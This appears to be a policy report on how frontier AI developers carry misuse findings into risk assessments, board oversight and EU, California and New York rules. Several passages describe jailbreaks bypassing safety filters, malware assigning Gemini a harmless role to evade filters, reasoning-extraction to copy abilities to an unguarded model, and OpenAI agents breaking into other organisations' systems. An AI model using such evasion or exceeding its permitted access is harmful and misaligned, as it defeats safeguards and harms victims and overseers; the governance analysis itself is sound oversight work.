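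In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group again wrote that lessons from its work go into product development, as changes to the classifiers or the model. It added that Google's AI development and trust and safety teams work closely with the threat intelligence, security and modelling teams. Anthropic describes the same process for turning findings into fixes. Google's account doesn't mention anyone comparing a finding with a capability level.

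Rodriguez and colleagues set a precedent for a deeper connection when they used the group's records to decide which cyber abilities to test. One of them, Raluca Ada Popa, later wrote with Anca Dragan Google's public post on the safety of its Gemini 4 Argon model (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). It is encouraging that at least one person who speaks for Google on a current model's safety has worked with the investigators' records, but signing a public post doesn't make anyone the accountable owner of a step.

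Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) places "Post-Launch Monitoring and Account Enforcement" in its chapter on mitigations. The misuse risk assessment begins eleven pages later and has its own sections on threat models. Google thus presents enforcement mainly as a safeguard, though the layout doesn't show whether the assessors also used enforcement cases as evidence.

In February, the investigators had not yet seen state-backed hackers or influence campaigns gain "breakthrough capabilities" from AI. Google published its post on Argon's safety on 13 October. On 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group released a report titled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. The threshold in the title refers to what attackers do, not to one of Google DeepMind's capability levels. But an assessor should want to know whether the cases behind the report contradict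 Argon's assessment, which was about a month old, because the assessment could need another look even if Argon hadn't changed.

### Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI

METR lists these four companies among the developers with published safety policies. The provisions described here date from 2025, and the companies may have changed them since.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is unrelated to OpenAI's document of the same name, gave the final decision on deployment to the executive officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance programme, or their delegates, identified only by role. Microsoft also planned to check covered models at least every six months for progress in techniques that improve a model after training, including better tools. These checks could detect that an older model had become more capable without waiting for a misuse case, but they might not catch a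 broken safeguard because they focused on capability.

Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, a leadership team, whose members Meta did not name, could approve a model, ask for more tests or require further safeguards. Meta also planned exercises with internal and outside experts to work out how people might use its models to cause a catastrophe, and a misuse finding would be a natural input to these. Meta has since published a safety and preparedness report for its Muse Spark model. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, which examines that report alongside documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, warns that readers sometimes get a summary of a company's judgement that they can only partly trace to the record of its decisions. From such a summary, outsiders would struggle to tell whether a misuse finding had influenced the result.

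Amazon was more specific about who should be warned. If an evaluation showed that a model had exceeded one of its critical thresholds, the testers had to report it to the senior vice president for the team that developed the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders then reviewed and approved the safeguards before deployment. Amazon also promised to re-evaluate deployed models before major updates that could make them meaningfully more capable. The extortion case involves neither a test result nor an update, so an investigator would have to persuade the testers to run a test before the reporting rule could apply.

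xAI, which develops the Grok models, came closest to naming accountable owners. Its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 stated an intention to designate "risk owners", with one each for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control as an example. Such a person would be an obvious contact for an investigator, although the owner's stated duty was to mitigate the risk, which is not quite the same as reopening an assessment. The company has since adopted a document with a different title. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), it assessed the model under a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework". It measured the model's behaviour for malicious use and loss of control, and tested its abilities in weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

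All four companies had someone to approve models. Amazon and xAI also specified who should be told about a danger or be responsible for a risk, but a misuse investigator still had no guaranteed way to start a reassessment.

### Large companies and platforms

A developer inside a large company has more ways to discover misuse, but a finding may have to pass through more departments. For example, Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the Android malware PROMPTSPY sent a description of the phone's screen to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fairly old model, and used the replies to tap and swipe. The malware also gave the model a harmless-sounding role to get past its safety filters.

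Google disabled the assets linked to the malware and protected Android phones against known versions, which was what mattered to the victims. The case also shows that criminals can build a cheap, old model into malware, a risk that staff busy assessing the newest model have little reason to look for. An assessor might still record "no change" after concluding that operating a phone screen falls far short of a critical capability. Or staff working on Android, the Gemini service and the model could each do their own jobs properly without anyone recording a decision about the risk assessment.

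Companies that run a social network or a cloud service may see the harm that follows a request as well as the request itself. Meta can see what people post on Facebook and Instagram, so it doesn't have to guess from a chat log whether anyone published what its AI produced. The same is true of the social network X, where Grok can generate a picture and post it, as it did with sexualised images of real people.

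The disadvantage is that platforms keep their own enforcement records, which moderators usually organise by post and account. If a moderator removes a harmful image and bans the poster, the record may not include the model, the prompt or the safeguard that failed. Someone at the company then has to combine evidence from two places.

Cloud companies face another complication because they sell access to other companies' models. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models and Amazon offers Anthropic's. If Amazon's staff caught a customer misusing Claude, the finding would bear mainly on Anthropic's risk assessment. Amazon could suspend the customer, but only Anthropic could reopen the assessment, so Amazon would have to send Anthropic the finding. Privacy terms might limit what Amazon could share.

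### When the developer releases the weights

Some developers let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Users can then run the model on their own machines. Google releases some models this way but keeps its main Gemini models on its own servers.

A developer of an open-weight model has no logs of what people do with their copies, no accounts to ban, and no way to patch those copies. Google DeepMind acknowledges that releasing weights may allow people to remove any safeguards trained into a model or deployed with it. The student's jailbreak would hardly matter here, because a more determined user could remove the safeguards altogether. So the risk assessment has to rest almost entirely on what the model can do and who might use it.

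Evidence of misuse must then come from victims, security companies or police, and it may not identify the model. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that it had for the first time found criminals with an exploit it believed AI had helped develop, for a previously unknown software flaw. The code had long explanatory notes, a tidy textbook style and an invented severity score, all typical of a language model. The group was highly confident that the criminals had used AI and didn't believe they had used Gemini, but it did not name the model. An open-weight developer could not tell from such evidence whether the finding belonged in its own assessment.

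Open weights make it easier to repeat the critical step. If investigators identify the model, a red team anywhere can test an exact copy, even years later, whereas a version on a company's servers may have changed or disappeared. But without logs, testers may not know what the criminals asked the model or how much of the work the criminals did themselves.

A developer can't recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded. If it reopens the risk assessment, though, it could stop distributing the model, warn defenders about the technique and, most importantly, avoid using the same mistaken estimate to justify its next release. These measures are weaker than restricting a hosted model, so the original decision to release the weights matters more. Google DeepMind allows for an open release if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks, and a later misuse case could show that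 this judgement was wrong.

Open models also affect other developers' assessments. Under Google's framework, a new model probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. A case of criminals using an unprotected open model could therefore make a similar Gemini model look more acceptable, even though the case shows that the capability is dangerous.

Even a company that keeps its weights private can lose track of how people use its model's abilities. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to extract Gemini's reasoning, apparently to reproduce it in another model. The group calls this intellectual property theft, but warns that attackers could copy a model's abilities into "an environment without guardrails". Google could not then see how people used the copy by monitoring Gemini.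 An investigator would probably send such a case to the lawyers, but an assessor who assumed that people could use Gemini's abilities only under Google's safeguards would also need to know about it.

### The seven steps compared

For Google DeepMind, "implied" and "none" mean the same in this table as in the earlier one for Anthropic and OpenAI. The other two columns show who could do each step.

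| Step | Google DeepMind | Developer that also runs the platform | Developer that releases weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect | Implied: automated monitoring, human reviewers and the threat intelligence group | Platform moderators or cloud security staff, as well as the model's own monitors | Victims, security companies, researchers or police |
| 2. Investigate | Implied: the threat intelligence group | Platform and model investigators, if they combine their records | Outsiders, usually without logs of the prompts |
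| 3. Escalate | None: Google mentions escalation procedures but gives no details | Staff on the platform, who must recognise that the case concerns the model | An outsider, who needs a contact at the developer |
| 4. Translate into evidence | Implied: the experts who assess capabilities and safeguards | The model's assessors, using evidence from both sides | Any red team with a copy of the weights |
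| 5. Reopen the assessment | None: a governance function reviews material updates to a safety case, but nobody has the published job of starting one | The model's developer, which may be a different company from the cloud provider | The developer |
| 6. Decide | Implied: the Launch Review forum, which approves releases | The developer can restrict the model; the platform can restrict its use there | The developer can change future releases but can't recall copies |
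| 7. Record and report | None | Both the platform and the developer need a record of the outcome | The developer, which may also need to warn the public |

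## What boards and safety committees are told

When executives leave a misuse finding out of a risk assessment, the directors are the last people inside the company who could correct them. How much they can do depends on four separate powers:

- to receive information that executives choose to send
- to demand information that executives haven't sent
- to approve a decision before it takes effect
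- to reverse a decision afterwards

Some senior bodies have none of these powers on the public record. Google's AGI Futures Council, for instance, offers advice. A body may also never use a strong power it has, such as halting a release, because its directors don't know about the jailbreak that would call for it.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit board has "visibility into processes" and may review decisions and require reports from the company's leaders. The full board may reverse a decision or order a different course. The framework doesn't require the committee's or the board's approval for a release.

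Directors with visibility into OpenAI's processes could learn how it handles jailbreaks in general without hearing about any specific one. They could demand a report on the student's jailbreak, but only if they already suspected that something like it existed.

OpenAI was more specific in September 2024, when it made the committee an independent oversight body. It said leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee and the board could delay a release until leaders had dealt with safety concerns. The committee would also receive regular reports on monitoring after release, and misuse findings would naturally belong in those reports.

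The committee's authority grew in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. OpenAI made commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had been reviewing the plan. The committee stayed with the nonprofit and can require safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. On safety and security questions, the directors of the business may consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns. The committee's chair can attend the business's board meetings without being a member.

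In a case like the extortion campaign, the commitment about thresholds would let the committee demand a filter without waiting for anyone to correct the model's low rating. But the commitments mainly concern what the committee may order, and someone would still have to tell it about the three accounts.

In September 2026, outsiders still couldn't tell how quickly such news arrived. Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about OpenAI agents that had broken into other organisations' systems. He asked when the safety committee had learned of the breaches, what part it had played in overseeing the investigation, and whether OpenAI had rejected or failed to carry out any of the committee's recommendations (Blumenthal, 2026). Models caused these incidents, but the answers would also suggest how quickly the committee hears about misuse. If it learned late that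 OpenAI's own agents had hacked another company, it probably wouldn't hear promptly about misuse by a student who had harmed nobody.

On the day of Blumenthal's letter, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, announced that he was joining the nonprofit board and the committee. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that he hoped to provide expertise as the committee oversees risk management. His main worry is that people will lose control of AI, a risk he put at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He didn't discuss misuse. He wrote that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but outsiders will find it hard to judge the committee that way while its reports stay private.

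In Europe, the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited have their own oversight role. Most of the investigators and assessors probably work for the American parent, so the Irish directors depend on what the parent sends them. If the parent's committee received a report on the student's jailbreak, the Irish board would need it too.

Boards may also struggle to overrule executives. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls that OpenAI's directors fired Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. That dispute was about trust in general, and a dated list of findings that executives had ignored would give directors firmer evidence.

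### Anthropic's board and trust

At Anthropic, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust share the oversight. The board legally runs the company. The trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, chooses most of the directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the law lets directors of a public benefit corporation consider the public interest but doesn't make them accountable to the public. Anthropic created the trust to supply that accountability.

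In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises the trust regular briefings on developments related to its Risk Reports, including model training, capability evaluations, mitigations and risk analyses. Misuse findings aren't on the list. Staff could easily raise the student's jailbreak in a briefing on mitigations, but they could also describe the filters and their test results without mentioning it.

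When Anthropic's executives send an approved Risk Report to the board and the trust, they must include their decision and the internal feedback on the report. That feedback could be the best way for a misuse finding to reach the directors and trustees. If an investigator complained that the passage on jailbreaks ignored the student's case, they should see the complaint even if the executives rejected it.

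Since version 3.2 of the policy, in April 2026, the trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report or of particular sections, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for the choice of reviewers. The trustees could therefore ask an expert to examine only the passage on jailbreaks. But Anthropic promises reviewers only the report and some time for follow-up questions and doesn't mention case files, so a reviewer might criticise the report's reasoning without learning that a case contradicted it.

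The board's quarterly updates on possible breaches of the policy include reports that Anthropic didn't substantiate. Anthropic also tells the board promptly about any substantiated breach that involves a material safety risk. But leaving a misuse finding out of a risk assessment isn't clearly a breach, so directors could receive an update that lists no possible breaches while the student's case sat in a queue. The outside review that Anthropic commissions roughly once a year would miss the omission too, because it checks whether staff followed the policy's main procedures, and the policy has no procedure for misuse findings.

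The board and the trust must approve a Risk Report only when a decision to go ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because other developers' models pose the risk anyway. Extra scrutiny makes sense here because the argument is so convenient for the company. Oddly, though, the directors and trustees would have to vote if Anthropic relied on the claim that criminals could simply use a competitor's model, but not if it relied on the claim that its own filters work. The student's jailbreak, a misuse finding, contradicts the claim about filters and has little to do with the one about competitors.

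Anthropic's policy contains no explicit power to reverse a decision. The board can still overrule executives under its ordinary legal authority, but the trust would have to persuade the directors or replace them. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board in early October as having seven seats, four of which belonged to the trust. One of the four was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three others. The chief executive could break a tie, so the executive whose risk decision was in dispute might have had the deciding vote.

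### Anthropic's share prospectus

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. The cover page of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, describes who elects the directors but not what they learn about safety. The trust generally elects and removes a majority of them. The founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

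In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. If he is right, trustees may be better placed to notice a conflict of interest than an outdated estimate about jailbreaks.

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an early November version of Anthropic's registration statement contained new text on AI safety. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 17 November, two days before the company went public.

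Experts quoted in Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, say the arrangements in the filing leave Anthropic wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when public benefit becomes costly. Sharma (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, similarly urges investors to test whether the authority to pause a release still holds after a missed revenue target. A misuse finding could easily lead to such a test, since the remedy may be to restrict a model that customers already pay for.

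### The four powers compared

| Body | Receive | Demand | Approve | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Briefings on major releases; reports on monitoring after release | Reports and information from leaders | No routine approval | Can require safeguards or halt a release |
| OpenAI's board | Mainly through the committee | Mainly through the committee | No routine approval | Can reverse a decision or order a new course |
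| OpenAI Ireland's directors | Implied by their oversight of systemic risks | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic's board | Approved Risk Reports with staff feedback; quarterly updates on possible breaches | Ordinary authority over executives | Policy changes; Risk Reports that lean heavily on marginal risk | Ordinary authority over executives |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Approved Risk Reports with staff feedback; regular briefings | An outside review of a Risk Report | The choice of outside reviewers; Risk Reports that lean heavily on marginal risk | Only indirectly, by replacing directors |

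### What Delaware law asks of directors

OpenAI's main business and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, so their directors have a legal reason to ask for information they aren't getting. In the *Caremark* case of 1996, a Delaware court wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure a system exists to bring important information to the board. Under the test later courts adopted, directors can be personally liable if they made no real effort to set up such a system, or if they set one up and then knowingly ignored it. Shareholders rarely win these cases because they have to show bad faith, not just carelessness.

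*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was a shareholder lawsuit over a board's alleged failure to monitor food safety. Blue Bell Creameries had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had seen warning signs for years, but the shareholder alleged that the board had no food safety committee, didn't regularly discuss food safety and didn't require managers to pass warnings on. The company answered that it followed food regulations and that its managers dealt with safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead. It held that directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor the risks most central to the business, which plainly included food safety for a company that made only ice cream. The court didn't decide whether the directors were liable, and the parties later settled.

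An AI developer could end up making Blue Bell's argument if its directors hear nothing about misuse because investigators ban dangerous users, engineers patch the filters, and executives handle the rest. Preventing catastrophic misuse is arguably as central to such a company as preventing listeria is to an ice cream maker. Anthropic would have particular trouble denying this, because the public purpose in its charter is the responsible development of advanced AI.

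There are good reasons to doubt that the duty reaches far, though. Courts have mostly applied it when a company broke the law and have been reluctant to extend it to ordinary business risks, and a customer's crime isn't automatically the developer's. Shareholders would also need to show that the company lost something, because they sue on its behalf, and the student's jailbreak cost it almost nothing.

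The standard for a reporting system is low as well. A board with a safety committee and quarterly updates has a system, even if misuse findings seldom reach the board through it. Leaving one jailbreak out of the board's papers would fall far short of bad faith. Directors would be more exposed to liability if they had received no reports on misuse for years while investigators recorded dozens of dangerous cases.

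In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware court held that corporate officers also have a duty to watch for serious warnings within their areas and report them upward. A safety executive who withheld a serious misuse finding might breach that duty. No Delaware court appears to have applied either the directors' or the officers' duty to the misuse of an AI model, and until November Anthropic had no public shareholders who might have brought such a case.

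### The letter from three dismissed OpenAI employees

Even a good reporting system depends on employees who are willing to use it. On 8 October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just fired, published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They argued that nobody at OpenAI could know what conduct was acceptable if something normal a month earlier could now get someone fired.

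Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the investigation of the summer's Hugging Face incident. Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases. They denied leaking to the press or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They wrote that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during it. They asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

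OpenAI rejected their account, saying the three had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it hadn't fired them for raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), which cites CNBC. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct that clearly violated its rules on handling information, but didn't disclose the specific reasons. OpenAI did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident. Korbak says the company told him, in person and not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. Wang says she was told she was fired for opening an executive's email. She and her co-authors say she opened it by accident and reported it within minutes.

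The letter is only modest evidence about whether bad news reaches OpenAI's directors. Its writers had just lost their jobs, and they describe their colleagues' fear without giving examples. The dispute is also mainly about information that left the company or that an employee shouldn't have seen, whereas a misuse finding sent to a board committee stays inside the company. According to the letter, Balesni had been discussing his work with board members and senior executives, so at least one employee below senior management had access to directors.

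An investigator at OpenAI could reasonably feel less safe after October, whichever side is right. A misuse file may contain a customer's private messages, a working attack and intelligence that a partner shared in confidence. If the investigator isn't sure who may see it, the cautious choice is to tell only a manager. The directors then learn only what the managers pass on, so they may never hear about the student's jailbreak, even if nobody deliberately hides it.

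OpenAI and Anthropic both have channels that help a little. OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about violations of the Preparedness Framework or about how the company implements it, and ignoring a misuse finding could count as an implementation problem. In March 2026, Anthropic published a policy that lets employees ask informally about a possible breach before deciding whether to report it, which helps those who are unsure of the rules. A simpler remedy would be a written rule that any investigator may send a finding to the board's safety committee, in a stated format and with the user's name removed. Investigators could then follow a procedure without needing courage or legal advice.

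### What a useful board report contains

A quarterly report on misuse findings could fit on one page. It should list every open finding that casts serious doubt on the risk assessment, along with how long it has been open, its disposition, and whether anyone disagrees. The entries below are invented and use the time limits from the sample severity table.

| Finding | Working days open | Claim in doubt | Disposition | Dissent |
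|---|---|---|---|---|
| A student's copied jailbreak got past the biological filters | 11 (limit 5) | Working jailbreaks are rarely public | None yet; engineers have patched the filter | The investigator says the patch doesn't correct the estimate |
| The model wrote an exploit for unskilled extortionists | 4 (limit 5) | The model can't do this for small groups | Assessment reopened; red team has reproduced the case | None |
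| Thieves used a customer's stolen key for three weeks | 14 (limit 15) | The company would soon notice a stolen key | "No change" proposed | The biology lead wants to check keys that are exempt from the filters |

A director can see without knowing any biology that the first finding is six days late and that someone has mistaken a patch for an answer. Dissent needs its own column because without it, the directors would see a routine "no change" in the third row and move on.

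The report should also include how many findings staff closed during the quarter and how many of those ended in "no change". If no findings are open, it should state how many cases investigators examined, because an empty table may only mean that nobody escalated anything. People who disagree should write their own entries, since a manager's summary of an objection tends to soften it.

It matters who presents the report, because the executive who approved the risk assessment has an interest in keeping the table short. Audit committees commonly deal with this problem by meeting internal auditors without executives present, and a safety committee could meet the head of threat intelligence in the same way.

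### Can directors judge misuse cases?

An executive might object that directors are the wrong people to review misuse findings. Most aren't security experts or biologists, and they meet for only a few hours at a time. A vivid story about a hacker could distract them from a duller but more important finding. Case files may also contain dangerous technical details or private conversations, and every extra reader makes a leak more likely.

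This is a strong argument against sending directors raw case files, but a much weaker one against sending them a one-page table. Blue Bell's directors needed to know that tests kept finding listeria and to ask what the managers were doing about it, but they didn't need to examine the bacteria themselves. Similarly, an AI developer's directors can ask why a finding is late, who disagrees and what would change the assessor's mind, and leave the technical judgement to the staff.

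The table has a weakness too, because someone has to decide what goes into it. If an investigator mistakenly gives the student's jailbreak a low score, the directors will never see it. One remedy is to show the committee two or three complete cases each quarter, with names and dangerous details removed. Someone outside the executive team should pick them at random from the closed files, and an independent expert should be there to explain them. A director with Christiano's background could question the scoring directly. A board without such a director would have to rely mostly on the expert to do this.

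## Responsibilities assigned by law and official codes

Company policies seldom make it anyone's job to send misuse findings to directors, so some findings may never reach them. Outside rules might assign that job. The largest developers have duties under a European code of practice, a California law, a New York law, and an accord between six companies and the White House.

None of these laws and codes makes a particular person responsible for carrying evidence from real use into the risk assessment. The European code comes closest, because it divides up responsibility for managing risk and lists events after which a company should reconsider its assessment. The two state laws mostly hold companies to procedures the companies write themselves.

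### The legal status of the EU Code

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", roughly the large-scale harms these models make possible. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply. Its Safety and Security chapter covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI.

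The experts who led the drafting of the Code call it "a voluntary tool" in a statement published with the full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A developer that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's obligations in some other way. For those that do sign, adherence to the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

The European Commission's AI Office supervises these developers. The AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine them, by up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is unclear whether the Commission has yet challenged any developer over an outdated risk assessment.

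### Four kinds of responsibility

Companies that sign the Code must, at every level, "clearly define responsibilities for managing the systemic risks" from their models. The Code distinguishes four kinds of responsibility. Companies have some freedom in assigning them, but the Code presumes that a company has done enough if it adopts the arrangement in the last column.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it in the Code's model arrangement |
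|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee or another independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks, the processes for assessing and reducing them, and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, with narrower duties for managers below them |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with those processes and checking on them | An executive with no responsibility for research or products, such as a chief risk officer |
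| Assurance | Giving the board grounds to believe that the processes are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

The Code assigns these responsibilities at five levels: the board or another independent body, the executives, the operational teams, and any internal and external auditors. Threat intelligence investigators belong to the operational teams. But in the arrangement the Code offers as a model, executives delegate to the managers in charge of activities that create the risk, such as a research field or a product. The head of threat intelligence runs neither, so a company could adopt this arrangement in full without giving that person a role.

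METR's template for developers follows the same design, which keeps risk assessment away from the people whose launch is at stake but requires evidence to pass from one executive's staff to another's. The executive in charge of products manages the response to serious incidents, so investigators would probably send their cases to that executive. The chief risk officer's duties include "conducting risk assessments". The Code doesn't make either executive responsible for getting the evidence from one to the other. At OpenAI, which assigns European compliance to its Irish subsidiary, the evidence may also have to pass between companies.

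Another measure requires the company's leadership to ensure that people with these responsibilities have suitable resources, including "access to information and knowledge". A chief risk officer could cite this when asking for the investigators' files, but would first need some reason to think the files contained something relevant.

The AI Office may know more about these arrangements than the public does. Each signatory must describe in its safety framework how it has allocated responsibility, and must give the office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of approving it. The public may get only a summary. The AI Office could ask Google, for example, who is responsible for each of the seven steps.

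### Monitoring and the Model Report

Under the Code, the developer puts its risk assessment in a Model Report, which the AI Office normally receives by the time the model goes on sale. The developer must also use the report to justify accepting the model's risks and to list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. OpenAI's practice of recording such conditions matches this requirement.

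After release, signatories must monitor the model, partly to find out whether the report needs an update. The Code's examples of monitoring include looking for patterns of use in known malware and on public forums, where the student found the jailbreak. They also include collecting "relevant information about breaches of the model's use restrictions", which fairly describes an enforcement record. But signatories only have to take the examples into account, so a company could rely on other methods and leave its enforcement records out.

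A signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification. The Code gives five examples of such grounds, and four of them could easily involve misuse:

- One of the conditions listed in the report has come about.
- People are using the model in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model "or a similar model".
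- Other developments suggest that the assessment is materially inaccurate.

The remaining example is a change in the model itself, and most of the companies' own triggers depend on such a change. The Code's wider list would also cover the extortion case, in which only the company's knowledge of the model had changed.

Under the phrase "or a similar model", one company's evidence could bear on another's risk assessment. If Anthropic publishes a near miss involving Claude, OpenAI may have grounds to reconsider its assessment of a comparable model. Somebody at OpenAI would then have to read Anthropic's threat reports to check OpenAI's own assessment, which is a different job from reading them to catch the same criminals.

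To update the report, the company must repeat the full assessment process, although it can keep any parts that remain valid. It must also explain the changes in a changelog and give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of approving it.

The Code sets no fixed number of days for completing an update. The company should finish it "within a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the grounds for it. The Code also does not specify whether a company becomes aware when an investigator closes the case or when an assessor reads it. If only the assessor's knowledge counts, the period for completing an update never begins when a finding doesn't reach an assessor.

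Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models every six months. They can skip an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and conditions of use "have not changed". The extortion case could fall under this exception, as it could under the looser one in OpenAI's own framework.

### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its governance duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk at 10^25 operations, so a cheap model like the one in the extortion case could fall under the EU rules but outside the California law.

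A large developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its response to critical safety incidents, and the "internal governance practices" that make sure staff carry out the framework. A company can meet this requirement by describing committees and procedures, because the law doesn't require it to say who is responsible. The framework must also cover reviews of risk assessments, but only those that are part of a decision to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. This doesn't cover a misuse finding about a model already on sale.

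SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, and California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. If a company wrote that its chief risk officer would review every serious misuse finding within 15 days, the state could enforce both the assignment and the deadline. This gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the text vague. For Anthropic, such a promise would carry more legal weight in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to satisfy SB 53, than in its voluntary scaling policy.

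SB 53 is stronger on employees who raise concerns. It protects staff responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An investigator who works on biological misuse would probably qualify, while one who works only on romance scams might not. Developers may not retaliate against these employees for reporting a violation of the law, or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The list of recipients doesn't include outside evaluators such as METR. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the report.

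Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports. They must give the employee who made the report monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least quarterly. They do not have to share a report with an officer or director whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing.

This is the only place in the American laws where an investigator's concern has a guaranteed route to the board, but an investigator can use it only by reporting a danger or a violation in good faith. An outdated estimate of how often jailbreaks appear may not seem like either, and many investigators will hesitate to treat a disagreement about evidence as a complaint against their employer.

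### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same size limits as SB 53. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the frameworks the two laws require as identical. New York's wording differs slightly in requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

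An earlier bill on the New York State Senate's website came closer to making someone responsible for carrying misuse findings into risk assessments. It would have required developers to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". Their responsibility would have been compliance in general, not getting misuse findings to assessors, but an investigator would have known whom to approach. The final law instead requires large developers to give the state three contacts for official inquiries, who have no stated duty to pass anything to the company's risk assessors.

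The final act also omits the whistleblower protections and outside audit requirement that were in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Other employment laws may protect an investigator in New York, but this act doesn't create a channel to the board.

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, notes that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules under the act. The office could perhaps rely on the words "in detail" to ask companies which employee does what.

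### Deadlines for reporting incidents

| Regime | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
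| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The EU reporting periods begin when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and California's when it discovers the incident. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) starts the 72 hours once the company knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so a developer there can't delay the deadline by putting off its formal decision.

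The two states define a critical safety incident narrowly, as stolen model weights, loss of control, models that deceive their developers, or harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The extortion campaign would almost certainly fall below these thresholds. In Europe, it could count as a serious cybersecurity breach, which the developer would have to report within five days.

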